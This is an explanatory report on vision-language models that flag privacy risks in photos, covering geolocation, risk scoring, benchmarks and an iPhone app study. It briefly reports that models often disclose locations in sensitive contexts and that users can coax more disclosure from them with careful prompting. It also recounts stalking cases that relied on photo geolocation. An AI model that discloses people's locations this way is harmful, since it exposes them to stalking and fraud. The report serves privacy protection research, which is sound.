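# Using vision-language models to warn people about privacy risks in their photos, and whether the warnings change behaviour

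## What a photo can reveal and what a warning is meant to change

A photo privacy warning is a message that appears before or during sharing and describes what a picture may reveal. Researchers have begun to produce these warnings with vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all accept pictures this way. Researchers hope that people who learn what a stranger could work out from a photo will crop it, cover part of it, send it to fewer people or keep it to themselves. *Imago Obscura* (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) cites a figure of 14 billion images shared a day, so there are many photos to check.

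### Three levels of disclosure in one holiday photo

In an ordinary holiday photo, a family is having a picnic in front of an old stone gate. A young girl looks straight into the camera, two adults sit close together behind her, and a parked car stands at the edge of the frame. The girl's father wants to post the picture the same afternoon.

Some of what a photo discloses is not visible in the image. Phones and digital cameras store metadata in each image file, in a format called Exif. According to Consumer Reports, this metadata records when, where and how someone took the photo, including exposure settings and altitude, and stays with the file when it is copied to a hard drive or uploaded to a website. If the phone's location setting was on, the file contains GPS coordinates. Anyone who receives the original file can read them with free software, without AI.

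A photo can also contain explicit identifiers, which identify a person or place directly. In this photo, they are the girl's face and the car's number plate; a readable address would be another. The technology news site The Markup (2020) warned that facial recognition had spread so widely that people in posted photos might be easy to identify.

The remaining level consists of inferences, which are conclusions that a viewer or model draws from a photo although nothing in it states them. They rest on contextual cues, details such as a roof style, a school crest or a tree species that reveal little alone but support a conclusion together. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) marks up such cues in several pictures. In one, the medieval look of a stone gate points to the Sterntor in Bonn. In another, the posture and closeness of two people sitting at a picnic suggest that they are close friends.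 By combining such cues in the father's photo, a stranger can identify the town and make a good guess at how the three people are related. Because the father posts the photo the same day, the stranger can also guess that nobody is at home.

Protecting privacy at this last level takes more away from the photo. Deleting metadata changes nothing visible, and few people mind a blurred number plate. But the family may have stopped there because of the gate, and the closeness of the adults is part of what makes the picture worth sharing.

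### Why removing the metadata no longer suffices

Much of the familiar advice about photo privacy concerns the file's metadata. The technology columnist Kim Komando, for instance, explains how to turn off a phone camera's access to location, and adds that the major social networks strip metadata from uploads by default. The advice still makes sense for original files that people share in other ways, but it doesn't address location clues visible in the picture, such as a recognisable gate.

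Determined people could find identifying information in what a photo shows long before chatbots could. The Markup reported in 2020 that amateur sleuths could do this using methods once available only to intelligence agencies, even when the photo's owner had locked down the metadata. The work took practice and patience, which presumably protected most families.

A VLM can do much of the work of identifying where a photo was taken. Nield (2026), in *What to remove from photos before posting online*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a picture of the Strand in London, and all three recognised it from the vehicles and buildings. When he tried a nearly empty road in Russia, with little visible except trees and road markings, all three identified only the country. The place does not always have to be famous, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reports that the journalist Kelsey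 Piper gave a photo of a beach to o3, then OpenAI's latest model, and with no further questions it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

False metadata may not hide where a photo was taken either. Willison (2025) describes a test by Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where street-level pictures were taken. Patterson planted fake GPS coordinates in image files and reminded o3 to read them. In one case, o3's reply placed the coordinates in suburban Bangkok but identified the scene in the photo as Andean coffee country.

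These are single trials, and people tend to share the striking ones. Larger tests have found similar results. In Jin and colleagues' location test, one current model placed about 40% of the unedited photos within half a kilometre of where they were taken. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Nowhere to Hide?* that most people do not know that widely available AI tools can locate their photos even after the GPS data are removed.

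### The same question from a stranger and from the owner

Jin and colleagues consider a non-expert attacker who uses tools that anyone can get. The attacker has one shared picture, without metadata and at whatever quality the platform provides, and no private knowledge of the victim. Such a person could start by uploading the father's photo to one of these tools and asking where it was taken. The definition excludes the platform's staff, acquaintances with inside knowledge and skilled investigators who spend hours on a case, so a photo that is safe from a casual stranger may still be unsafe from them.

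The father can't count on the model to refuse, either. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang et al. (2026) tested whether 14 leading VLMs name a location only as precisely as the situation in the picture calls for. The models often disclosed too much in sensitive contexts, and users could get them to disclose even more with carefully worded prompts.

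But the father can ask a chatbot first. Nield suggests giving one a picture from your last holiday to see whether it can work out where you were. Unlike the stranger, the father knows the true answer, so he can tell a correct inference from a confident mistake. However, he has to hand the photo to whoever runs the model. He also has to think of asking, and someone who sees only a nice picture of a picnic has little reason to do so. A warning that appears unprompted is meant to solve this last problem.

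### What can go wrong after posting

Monteiro and colleagues list embarrassment, job loss, identity theft, stalking and harassment among the harms that earlier research links to violations of image privacy. Privacy International adds covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them. Targeted fraud doesn't even require an address. A message to the girl's grandmother that mentions Bonn, the picnic and a stolen wallet would be more believable than one without those details.

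A Tokyo case shows how little a stalker may need from a photo to find someone. In September 2019 police arrested a 26-year-old man on suspicion of stalking and assaulting a 20-year-old woman whom Japanese media described as a pop idol. Euronews' *Stalker studied pop idol's pupil images to find her location, police say* (2019) cites Japanese media reports that he identified her train station from the reflection in her eyes in a high-resolution selfie, using Google Street View, and studied her other pictures to find her home. RNZ's *Selfie warning* (2019) says he waited at the station and followed her from there. The police official who confirmed the arrest would not discuss the method, so the detail of the reflection rests on press reports. Neither account involves a VLM. The suspect reportedly located one woman by hand, but software now offers to locate photos in seconds. 404 Media's *The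 Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reported that some members of the public who used GeoSpy, an AI tool that locates photos from features such as soil and architecture, asked for help with stalking specific women.

The harm may also fall on someone other than the person who posts. The girl in the picnic photo and the owner of the parked car have no say in whether the father posts it. A warning to him can protect them only if he cares about their exposure as well as his own.

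### From warning to result

For a warning to leave anyone safer, several things have to happen in turn. The table follows them through the picnic photo.

| Link in the chain | What has to happen | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model connects the gate with Bonn | Compare its answer with the true location |
| Noticing | The father reads the warning instead of tapping it away | Screen recording, or asking him later what it said |
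| Understanding | He grasps that the gate discloses the town even without GPS data | Ask him to explain the risk in his own words |
| Intention | He plans to crop out the gate or send the photo only to relatives | Questionnaire or interview |
| Action | He crops it or narrows the audience | Log of the app, or the post itself |
| Effect | A stranger's model can no longer find the town | Question a VLM about the version he posted |

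Even if each of the six links usually holds, most risky photos may not end up safer, because the probabilities multiply. As a hypothetical example, if each link held in 80% of the cases where the previous one held, about 26 in 100 risky photos would end up safer (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26).

Research on product warnings has long studied the middle of this chain. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) summarises a model by the warnings researcher Michael Wogalter, in which a message must draw attention, hold it long enough to be read, make sense, fit with what the person already believes and give them a motive before they act. Repetition weakens the early steps, because people pay less attention to a warning the more often they meet similar ones. Researchers have observed this effect, called habituation, even in brain scans.

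Wogalter also argued that warnings belong only on hidden hazards, such as a room full of invisible fumes, and not on obvious ones, such as a sharp knife. By that standard, a warning about the number plate may be unnecessary, because the father may already know the risk. A warning about the gate makes more sense, since he has probably never thought of the gate as information about himself. Older detectors, built to look for faces and plates, would also miss this kind of clue.

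### Awareness, motivation and ability

Das, Faklaris and colleagues propose a framework for the wider question of why most people do not take the simple protective steps that experts recommend. They sort the reasons into three barriers.

Awareness is whether people understand which threats matter to them and how they could respond, which takes more than noticing a single alert. Motivation is whether they want to act. Someone may understand a threat and still decide that protection is too much trouble, that it is somebody else's job or that it will look paranoid. Ability is whether they can turn the intention into an effective step with the tools they have. Das and colleagues treat all three as necessary and partly dependent on one another. The father may not know that the gate is recognisable, he may know and want it in the picture anyway, or he may want it gone and not know how to remove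 it without ruining the photo.

In their account, three features of protective behaviour make each barrier higher. It is preventive, so its reward is that something bad doesn't happen. It is secondary to whatever the person was doing, which here is sharing photos. And it is abstract, because few people can picture how a threat reaches them or how a given step stops it.

Warnings mostly address awareness. Sauvik Das, who also co-wrote *Imago Obscura*, says in *What Inhibits Good Cybersecurity and Privacy Behaviors?* that the remedies he knows of for low awareness centre on warnings and notifications. The 2022 review borrows a distinction between three kinds of prompt from the behaviour researcher B. J. Fogg. A signal reminds people who are already willing and able to act, a spark adds a motive, and a facilitator makes the step easier. Many existing security and privacy warnings are signals,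 yet few people are both willing and able to act. A message saying only that the gate is recognisable would be another signal, but adding a button that replaces the gate would also make it a facilitator.

The framework does not cover whether the warning identifies the risk correctly or whether the person's response removes it. It grew mostly out of standard security advice, such as keeping software up to date, where experts already agree on the threat and the remedy. With a photo, the model may misjudge the risk, and the father may crop out the gate but leave in a church tower that still identifies the town. Residual leakage is what a viewer or model can still infer after such an edit.

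### The awareness-action gap and the evidence for it

The awareness-action gap is the difference between the share of people who recognise a risk and the share who take protective action. Protective action means a recorded step that reduces exposure, namely editing the photo, narrowing the audience, delaying the post or not posting. If 70 of 100 warned users recognise that their photo discloses a location and 20 of them edit or restrict it, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is also small when hardly anyone recognises the risk, so a small gap is not necessarily a good result. A large gap does not prove that people are careless, because some may have weighed the risk and accepted it.

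Measuring the gap takes different kinds of evidence, which are not interchangeable. Questionnaires record what people say they know or feel, often minutes after a researcher has told them about the danger, when the expected answer is obvious. Stated intentions are people's predictions of what they will do, made before friends are waiting for the photo and the edited version turns out to look worse. Privacy researchers call the mismatch between professed concern and behaviour the "privacy paradox". Recording what people do avoids both problems, but it shows only that they acted. Finding out whether the photo became safer requires testing the edited file.

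Self-reported behaviour is easy to confuse with recorded behaviour when figures for both appear together. Das and colleagues report that 12% of US internet users use password managers. They also report that less than a tenth of people with Google accounts had turned on two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity, by early 2018. The password-manager figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey, so it depends on what people said about themselves, while Google's systems can count enrolments.

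Even when a study records what people do, it needs a control group of comparable participants who get no warning, because some people crop their photos or limit the audience without prompting. If 12 of 100 unwarned users protect their photos, the warning in the example above accounts for about 8 of the 20 protective acts. The comparison matters most for photos that are never posted, because the reason is often unclear. The father may have heeded the warning, his daughter may have asked him not to post the picture, or he may have forgotten about it.

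## How a model decides that a photo is risky

Before software can warn the girl's father about his picnic photo, it has to decide that the photo is risky. To make that decision, researchers have trained classifiers on a fixed list of private attributes, asked a VLM directly whether a picture is private, and asked a VLM to reason about what a stranger could infer from several cues together. These methods appeared roughly in that order, but the newer ones are not always more accurate.

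### Classifiers trained on a fixed list

In *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2017) set out to extend privacy settings to the content of images. A phone can withhold a photo's GPS coordinates because the file stores them in a labelled field. There is no such field for a number plate, so software has to find the plate in the image before it can apply the user's privacy settings.

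No standard list of private attributes existed either. The researchers drafted 104 attributes from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, the US Privacy Act of 1974, the rules of sites such as Twitter and Reddit, and the pictures people were posting there. After dropping attributes with too few clear examples and merging similar ones, they had 68. One is a "safe" label for photos with nothing private in them, and the other 67 include faces, fingerprints, tattoos and email addresses. Annotators then labelled 22,167 photos, nearly all from Flickr, with about five attributes each. Researchers still test VLMs on this dataset, called VISPR.

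A neural network trained on 10,000 of these photos did well on faces, passports and tickets. It did badly on small details, such as a credit card in a child's hand, and on relationships and vehicle ownership, which depend on combining several cues. In the picnic photo it would probably have found the girl's face and perhaps the number plate, but not worked out how the three people are related.

The Visual Privacy Advisor turns these attributes into a personal risk score. Each user rates how private each attribute is, from 1 to 5. The software multiplies that rating by the classifier's confidence that the attribute is present, and the highest product becomes the photo's score:

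risk = max over all attributes *a* of (confidence in *a* × user's rating of *a*)

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 95% to a face, which the father rates 4, and 60% to a number plate, which he rates 5. Multiplying each probability by its rating gives 3.8 and 3.0, and the photo gets the higher score, 3.8. If he rates landmarks 2, the gate's product can't exceed 2, so it can't change the photo's score, even though a stranger can learn much more from a face and a town together than from a face alone.

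Orekondy and colleagues asked 305 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk how violated they would feel if they accidentally shared each attribute in public. The answers varied, and the researchers sorted the participants into 30 profiles. Most participants ranked the attributes similarly, but a minority were especially concerned about disclosing their politics, religion or sexual orientation.

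A smaller study, with 50 responses per attribute, compared these stated preferences with judgements of actual images. Participants looked at groups of three to six photos, imagined that they were the person shown and rated how comfortable they would be sharing them publicly. They then rated the same attribute described in words. The two ratings agreed for credit cards and passports, but people rated pictures of families and cars with visible plates as less private than their stated preferences implied. They rated pictures showing names and birthplaces as more private, perhaps because those photos often showed official documents. The picnic photo shows a family and a number plate, two things whose risk people tended to underrate in pictures.

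Orekondy and colleagues concluded that their software followed participants' preferences better than the participants themselves did, though the margin was small. On the five-point scale, the best version was off by an average of 1.03 points and the participants by 1.10. A simpler version that used the formula above was off by 1.27, but it identified private images better than the participants did.

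The comparison also assumes that the rating in words is correct. Someone who calls family details private but willingly shares a family picture may have overlooked the risk, or may care less than they thought. The two questions were also worded differently, with one asking about an accident and the other about comfort. Nobody judged their own photos, which they would presumably be more eager to share.

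### Asking a VLM whether a photo is private

Researchers can ask a VLM in plain English whether a photo is risky, without giving it a list of attributes. They call this zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained for that task.

*Zero-Shot Image Privacy Classification with Vision-Language Models* (Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) compares three open VLMs with S2P, a much smaller classifier trained to relate privacy to types of scene. The researchers asked each VLM, "Is this image likely to contain private information?" They chose LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM because these had come top among open models in an earlier privacy benchmark. One of the two test sets was PrivacyAlert, with 1,796 photos, a quarter of which people had labelled as private.

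| Model | Parameters | Private photos it flagged | Public photos it left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 13 billion | 89% | 57% | 73% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 billion | 30% | 94% | 62% |
| MiniCPM | 8.5 billion | 10% | 99% | 54% |
| S2P | 24 million | 63% | 88% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the two columns before it, is a fairer measure here than plain accuracy, because a program that called every photo public would be right 75% of the time, more often than LLaVA (65%), without identifying a single private photo. The best system in the comparison combined objects, scenes and users' tags, and reached 83%.

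S2P also took only about a hundredth of a second per photo on an old graphics card, while LLaVA took half a second on one of the most powerful chips then available. But LLaVA coped better with degraded images. Its answers changed little under heavy JPEG compression, which matters because social media apps often compress uploaded photos.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Baia and colleagues told LLaVA to imagine that it was about to upload the photos to a social network, its plain accuracy rose to 82%. But its balanced accuracy fell slightly, and the two figures imply that it now caught only about half of the private photos. A developer who looked only at plain accuracy could therefore report an improvement and release a tool that misses far more private photos than before.

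Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, found even larger swings. They tested five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, first asking whether an image violated any privacy policy and then adding a list of risk categories drawn from privacy law. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. On VISPR, the list raised Llama 3.2's score from 62 to 79 but lowered DeepSeek-VL's from 76 to 39. InstructBLIP went from calling nearly every photo safe to calling nearly every photo private.

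Identifying the type of risk was even harder. Llama 3.2 was the best of the five models at this, but it flagged biometric data in only 2% of the photos that contained it, partly because the models often labelled the main subject of a photo as "background individuals". Llama found half of the photos with location clues, but only 15% of its location flags were correct.

All of these models are small or old by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what the best VLMs can do in late 2026. They are relevant to tools meant to run on a phone, which will probably use models of this size.

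### Reasoning about several cues together

Details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postal code, date of birth and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to photos in its Compositional Privacy Risk Taxonomy (CPRT), which sorts 22 attributes into four levels. Each level has a yes-or-no question, and an attribute belongs to the first level whose question is answered yes.

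| Level | Question | Examples | In the picnic photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it permanently tied to one person and enough to identify them? | Recognisable face, passport number | The girl's face |
| 2 | Does it refer to a person or reveal something sensitive about them? | Full name, number plate, medical diagnosis | Number plate, apparent ethnicity |
| 3 | Can it help to identify or profile someone when combined with other details? | Occupation, hobbies, town | Age, gender, location clue, activity |
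| 4 | Is it usually harmless but private in some situations? | Home interior, expensive watch | The car |

A photo then gets 330 points for each Level 1 attribute, 30 for each at Level 2, 5 for each at Level 3 and 1 for each at Level 4. With these weights, one attribute always outweighs all the attributes at lower levels combined. For example, all the attributes at Levels 2, 3 and 4 add up to 329 points, one fewer than a single Level 1 attribute such as a face.

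On the reading in the table, the picnic photo has one attribute at Level 1, two at Level 2, four at Level 3 and one at Level 4:

330 + (2 × 30) + (4 × 5) + 1 = 411 points

The last step converts points into a score between 0 and 1. The highest level present fixes a band, which for Level 1 runs from 0.711 to 1. A photo with a single Level 1 attribute and nothing else sits at the bottom of that band, and one with all 22 attributes, worth 1,319 points, sits at the top. A square root sets the position in between:

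√((411 − 330) / (1,319 − 330)) ≈ 0.29

0.711 + 0.29 × (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.79

Now suppose the father covers the faces and the plate, and ethnicity can no longer be inferred. The remaining 21 points put the photo in the Level 3 band, which runs from 0.292 to 0.514, and its score drops to 0.47. If he then removes the gate, the score falls only to 0.44.

That last step shows a weakness of the formula, which gives every Level 3 attribute the same five points. The gate discloses the town, and removing it does more to stop a stranger than hiding, say, the girl's gender. Because of the square root, each additional cue also tends to add less than the one before, even though a third detail may be the one that narrows thousands of candidates down to one. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge that attributes within a level differ in identifying power and that some combinations are worse than the sum of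 their parts. CPRT is therefore better at ranking kinds of photo than at telling someone which detail to remove.

It is still a useful measure for VLMs. Jin and colleagues used it to assess general privacy risk in 500 images when they tested VeilLens, a tool that edits a photo and checks what private information it still reveals. Tsaprazlis and colleagues used it to grade eight models on 6,736 photos from VISPR. They asked each model to score every photo's risk from 0 to 1, once without guidance and once with the four levels in the prompt, but never showed the models the formula.

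Without guidance, the strongest models ranked photos by risk fairly well but scored them too low. GPT-5.2's scores were 0.20 too low on average and fell in the right band for 32% of photos. When the prompt included the risk levels, that share rose to 63%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 40% to 70%. A vaguer prompt, which explained only that harmless details can combine, helped much less and sometimes made the results worse.

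The remaining errors were mostly in the middle of the scale. Models tended to treat privacy as nearly all or nothing, and they rated photos as too safe when the risk came from a combination of cues, such as a location and someone's age. In a further test, the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to assume that every face in 100 photos was perfectly anonymised. Photos with identity documents kept their high scores. But for photos in medical settings, the unguided model often mentioned the sensitive information in its reasoning and still gave a score near zero. Such a model is likely to wrongly reassure the father about a photo like his, with the faces covered but the gate still in view.

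These percentages measure agreement with CPRT, and nobody has shown that a higher score means more harm. The correct answers also came partly from the models under test. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash decided which attributes each photo contained, and Gemini 3 Flash then scored highest. Tsaprazlis and colleagues reply that spotting attributes and judging overall severity are different tasks. That is true, but models that helped produce the answers were still tested against them. When 17 people answered the same 22 questions for 65 of the photos, they agreed with one another 87% of the time. Agreement between models and people was lowest, at under 60%, for Level 3, which includes the location clues.

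### Inferring a fact and judging whether it is sensitive

Recognising the gate as the Sterntor is a matter of fact, but deciding whether it is a problem to reveal the town takes judgement, because the answer depends on who sees the post. The girl's grandmother may already know where the family went, while a stranger learns that their house is empty.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on what the information is, who it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A photo shows only some of these things. A model can see a child and a gate, but it can't know whether the father is posting to four relatives or to the whole internet unless someone tells it.

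Yang et al. tested the two abilities side by side in a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They chose 1,200 real photos with sensitive content such as children, protests or bystanders, and favoured places that were hard to recognise. Annotators answered seven questions about each photo, such as whether the photographer meant to show the location and whether a face was visible. The last question was how much a model should disclose: nothing or only something very vague, the city or country, or the exact place. A political protest calls for disclosing nothing, while a landmark in Las Vegas usually calls for the exact place, because the person who shared the photo presumably wanted people to recognise it.

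When the researchers simply asked where a photo was taken, the best model, o3, chose the appropriate level of detail in 49.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-5 was too precise for 47.6% of the photos. When the annotators wanted no location disclosed, GPT-5 disclosed one 83.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 20.4% of the time. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was too vague for 39.2% of all the photos.

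Models did better when the researchers asked them to choose the level directly, in a multiple-choice question with a summary of the annotators' rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash then agreed with the annotators on 66.6% of photos, up from 47.5% when it had simply answered the location question. The 66.6% figure is more relevant to a warning tool, since the tool's developer can write the criteria into the prompt, but the model still chose the wrong level for one photo in three.

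The same experiment measured how well the models could locate photos. When asked the plain question, GPT-5 placed 28.7% of them within a kilometre and 43.2% within 25 kilometres. When the researchers narrowed the question step by step from country to city, the share within 25 kilometres rose to 52.9%. Yang et al. counted refusals as complete misses, so the models' real ability was probably higher. They also tested only models from 2025 and earlier. In November 2026, Jin and colleagues reported about 40% within half a kilometre, but they used different photos, so the difference between the two results doesn't reliably measure progress.

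Larger models located photos more accurately, but they were not reliably better at judging what to disclose. GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice version (61.0% against 59.8%). Developers can't count on the next model to judge disclosure better just because it locates photos better. Examples seem to help more than model size. When the researchers gave GPT-5 three similar photos with the annotators' answers, its over-disclosure rate fell by 24.9%.

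A tool could also avoid much of the judgement by telling the father what the gate reveals and letting him decide whether it matters. That works well for one photo, but across a holiday album it would produce a message for nearly every picture with a recognisable background.

### Why people disagree about the right label

All these accuracy figures rest on the assumption that each photo has a correct answer. That is reasonable for a question like "is there a passport in this picture?", but the answer to "is this private?" depends on whom you ask.

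DIPA2, a dataset by Xu and colleagues, records how people from different cultures perceive the privacy risk of individual objects in photos. Its categories include food, toys and tables, which few developers would think of as private. In their 2025 evaluation, Tsaprazlis and colleagues argue that noisy labels make DIPA2 less suitable for testing models. But this noise may reflect real differences in how people perceive risk, which a warning tool has to accommodate.

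In February 2026, Akcay, Rao and colleagues reported a controlled study of the same question in *More than Meets the Eye*. They showed 92 people AI-generated pictures of a face, a piece of paper or a screen, and varied the objects in the background. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing the main object. A face alone averaged 3.13. The average fell to 1.65 with medicine in the background and to 2.61 with a second face, but only to 2.96 with a landmark.

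People also disagreed about which background object mattered least for the face. Of the 92 people, 29 chose the landmark, 21 the second face, 21 the tattoo, 19 the poster and 2 the medicine. A tool that ignored tattoos would suit some of them and annoy others. The landmark, the most common choice, is among the strongest clues a VLM can use to work out where a photo was taken. A tool that learned what to flag from people's ratings would therefore learn to ignore location clues such as the father's gate.

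Setting also seemed to matter. Participants who saw a face in a café were 0.81 points more comfortable than those who saw one in an office. However, the café pictures showed a woman and the office pictures a man, and different participants rated each set, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. The sample was also unusual, because Akcay and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and a quarter of the participants had a doctorate.

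Detailed rules can produce much more agreement. In the location benchmark, two trained annotators who followed written guidelines reached an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but the researchers wrote them, drawing on privacy and human rights law, and the father might choose different ones.

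Another option is to learn each user's preferences. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people which of nine versions of a disclosure they would accept in a series of everyday situations. The versions ranged from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. The researchers then had models predict the same person's choices in a new situation. With six earlier situations to learn from, GPT-5.4 was right 72% of the time, while always predicting yes or always predicting no would be right about half the time. The situations were written descriptions without photos, so the result is only weak evidence of what a personal photo adviser could do.

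### How rare risks produce false alarms

The share of warnings that are false depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is the proportion of photos that are risky. For example, LLaVA flagged 89.33% of the private photos in PrivacyAlert and mistakenly flagged 42.57% of the public ones.

In a set of 1,000 photos with the same proportion of risky ones as the test (250), LLaVA would flag 223 of the risky photos and 319 of the 750 safe ones, so 59% of its 542 warnings would be false alarms. If only 50 of the 1,000 photos were risky, it would flag 45 of them and 404 safe ones, and 90% of the warnings would be false. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second set has fewer risky photos and more safe ones.

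The table shows the same calculation for a rarer risk and adds a much better hypothetical detector, which catches 90% of risky photos and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Risky photos per 1,000 | LLaVA: correct warnings | LLaVA: false alarms | LLaVA: share false | Better detector: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 223 | 319 | 59% | 14% |
| 50 | 45 | 404 | 90% | 51% |
| 10 | 9 | 421 | 98% | 85% |

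When one photo in twenty is risky, about half of the warnings from even the better detector are false. False warnings annoy people and also lead to habituation, so someone who has dismissed 20 of them is less likely to read the correct warning about the gate.

A developer can make the model less quick to warn, but it then misses more risky photos. MiniCPM is the extreme example. In the first case above, it would give only 36 warnings, about 25 of them correct, and would miss the other 225 risky photos.

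Benchmarks are a poor guide to how many of the photos in someone's camera roll are private, because researchers deliberately collect private images. In the version of VISPR that Tsaprazlis and colleagues used in 2025, 63% of the test photos counted as private. The rate also depends on the definition. Under CPRT, any recognisable face puts a photo in the highest band, so a tool that warned at Level 1 would flag almost every family picture. Those warnings would be correct, but the father already knows that his daughter is in the photo. If the tool warned him only about things he hadn't noticed, such as the gate, fewer photos would count as risky, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings unless the detector also improved.

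### Where the check runs

The most capable VLMs run in data centres, so a cloud-based tool has to receive a photo before it can assess whether sharing it is safe. To check the picnic picture, the father would have to send a company an image showing a child's face, a number plate and a location clue. If he then decided not to post it, the company would still have received it.

Running the model on the phone avoids this. Small classifiers such as S2P should run there easily, but S2P only labels a photo private or public and can't explain that the gate reveals the town. Small VLMs can explain, but they miss a lot without special training. In the CPRT test, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL put only 31% of photos in the right band, even with the levels in the prompt, and its scores were much too low on average.

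Training narrowed the gap considerably. After Tsaprazlis and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on labelled photos from another part of VISPR, it placed 63% correctly, level with GPT-5.2 and behind Gemini 3 Flash at 70%. It also misclassified Level 3 photos as safe less often than Gemini did. However, the training and test labels came from the same procedure, so the model may partly have learned to reproduce that procedure's labels. Its 8 billion parameters are also a lot for a phone, taking up about 4 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. The researchers ran their open models of this size on an A100, a data-centre chip.

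Fine-tuning on risk levels also adds little geographical knowledge. In the location benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini located 16.1% of photos to within a kilometre and the full GPT-4.1 located 23.0%, although part of that gap may come from the smaller model declining to answer more often. A model that doesn't recognise the Sterntor can describe it only as an old building. The stranger can use a large model, so the phone's check would fail on photos that only a large model can locate.

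Combining the two is difficult. If the phone sent only suspicious photos to the cloud for a second check, it would upload the most sensitive ones, and the cloud model would never check the risky photos the phone had missed. The phone could instead use small detectors to find and cover faces and number plates before uploading photos. The cloud model could still recognise the gate and warn the father, but the company running the model would then learn where the photo was taken.

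## A phone app that showed people their photos could be located

Even an accurate detector protects people only if they respond to its warnings. To study how people might respond, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an iPhone app that checks photos for location clues, which they describe in *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*. Nineteen people used the app on their own photos for two weeks, and the researchers then interviewed them. The app used OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that also accepts images and so counts as a VLM.

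### How the app worked

The app takes the user through three phases: analysis, editing and review. In the analysis phase, it runs two checks. The first uses Tesseract, Google's text-recognition engine, to find readable text such as a street name or a sign. The app shows how many pieces of text it found and, when the user taps this result, draws a red box around each one. The second check sends the photo to GPT-4 with the question "Can you identify the location where this photo was taken?" and displays any landmarks or points of interest in the answer.

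The app supplies the question, so users don't have to write one. Ma and colleagues built it in because, in an earlier experiment, more than half of the people who used an LLM-based search tool to locate photos had trouble wording their queries.

In the editing phase, users can blur, crop or cover parts of the photo. The blur button puts a mosaic over the areas inside the red boxes, and the sticker button covers them with an emoji. Users can also make these edits by hand anywhere else in the picture.

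In the review phase, the app analyses the edited photo again and reports whether any location clues remain. The user can then edit further or save the photo to the phone's gallery, but has to post it from another app. The second analysis uses the same tools as the first, so it will probably miss any clue the first one missed.

In the picnic photo, the first check might draw a box around the number plate, and the second, which uses GPT-4, might identify the Sterntor. Neither looks for faces, so the app would not warn the father about his daughter's face.

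When GPT-4 identifies a landmark, a message at the bottom of the screen recommends posting such photos "only after you have left the area", so that they don't reveal where the user is now. This is the only written warning the study describes. The researchers chose a warning because famous bridges and well-known buildings are hard to mask. In one of their examples, hiding some text made a photo's location undetectable and barely changed the picture, but in another, blurring or removing enough of the background would have spoiled a participant's photo of a mountain landscape.

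In Fogg's terms, the editing buttons are facilitators and the landmark message is a signal. Delaying a post protects the user only from someone who wants to know where they are at that moment. A picture of somebody's home or regular café reveals just as much a week later. The father could also follow the advice exactly by posting from the next town while the family's house was still empty.

### Who took part

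Ma and colleagues used a university notice board to recruit adults with iPhones who posted photos at least once a week and had at least 100 followers. The 15 women and 4 men who took part were 19 to 37 years old (average 25.8), and all used Instagram. Fourteen posted at least three times a week, and nine had more than 1,000 followers. Each participant received a $65 gift voucher.

In a 15-minute lab session, the researchers explained the study, helped participants install the app and demonstrated its features. They then asked participants to use the app every day for 14 days, preferably on photos they planned to post or had already posted. If a photo was already online, participants could respond to a warning only by deleting or restricting the post. After the two weeks, each participant came back for an interview of about 45 minutes to an hour.

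The study had no control group, and the paper reports no measurement of what participants knew about location risks before they used the app. The evidence that their awareness rose therefore comes from their own recollections.

### Which photos the app flagged

Participants analysed 682 photos, an average of 35.9 each, or between two and three a day. The app flagged 54.7% of the photos as possibly revealing a location. Ma and colleagues break down only the flagged photos, so the shares of all photos and the photo counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

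| What the app found | Photos | Share of flagged photos | Share of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 192 | 51.5% | 28.2% |
| Landmark or point of interest only | 80 | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Both | 101 | 27.1% | 14.8% |
| Neither | 309 | – | 45.3% |

Across the rows, the app found text in 43% of all photos and a landmark in 26.5%. The automatic blur and sticker buttons work on boxed text, so they could fully fix only the photos in the first row. The other 181, nearly half of the flagged photos, would still show the landmark after the user had covered every word.

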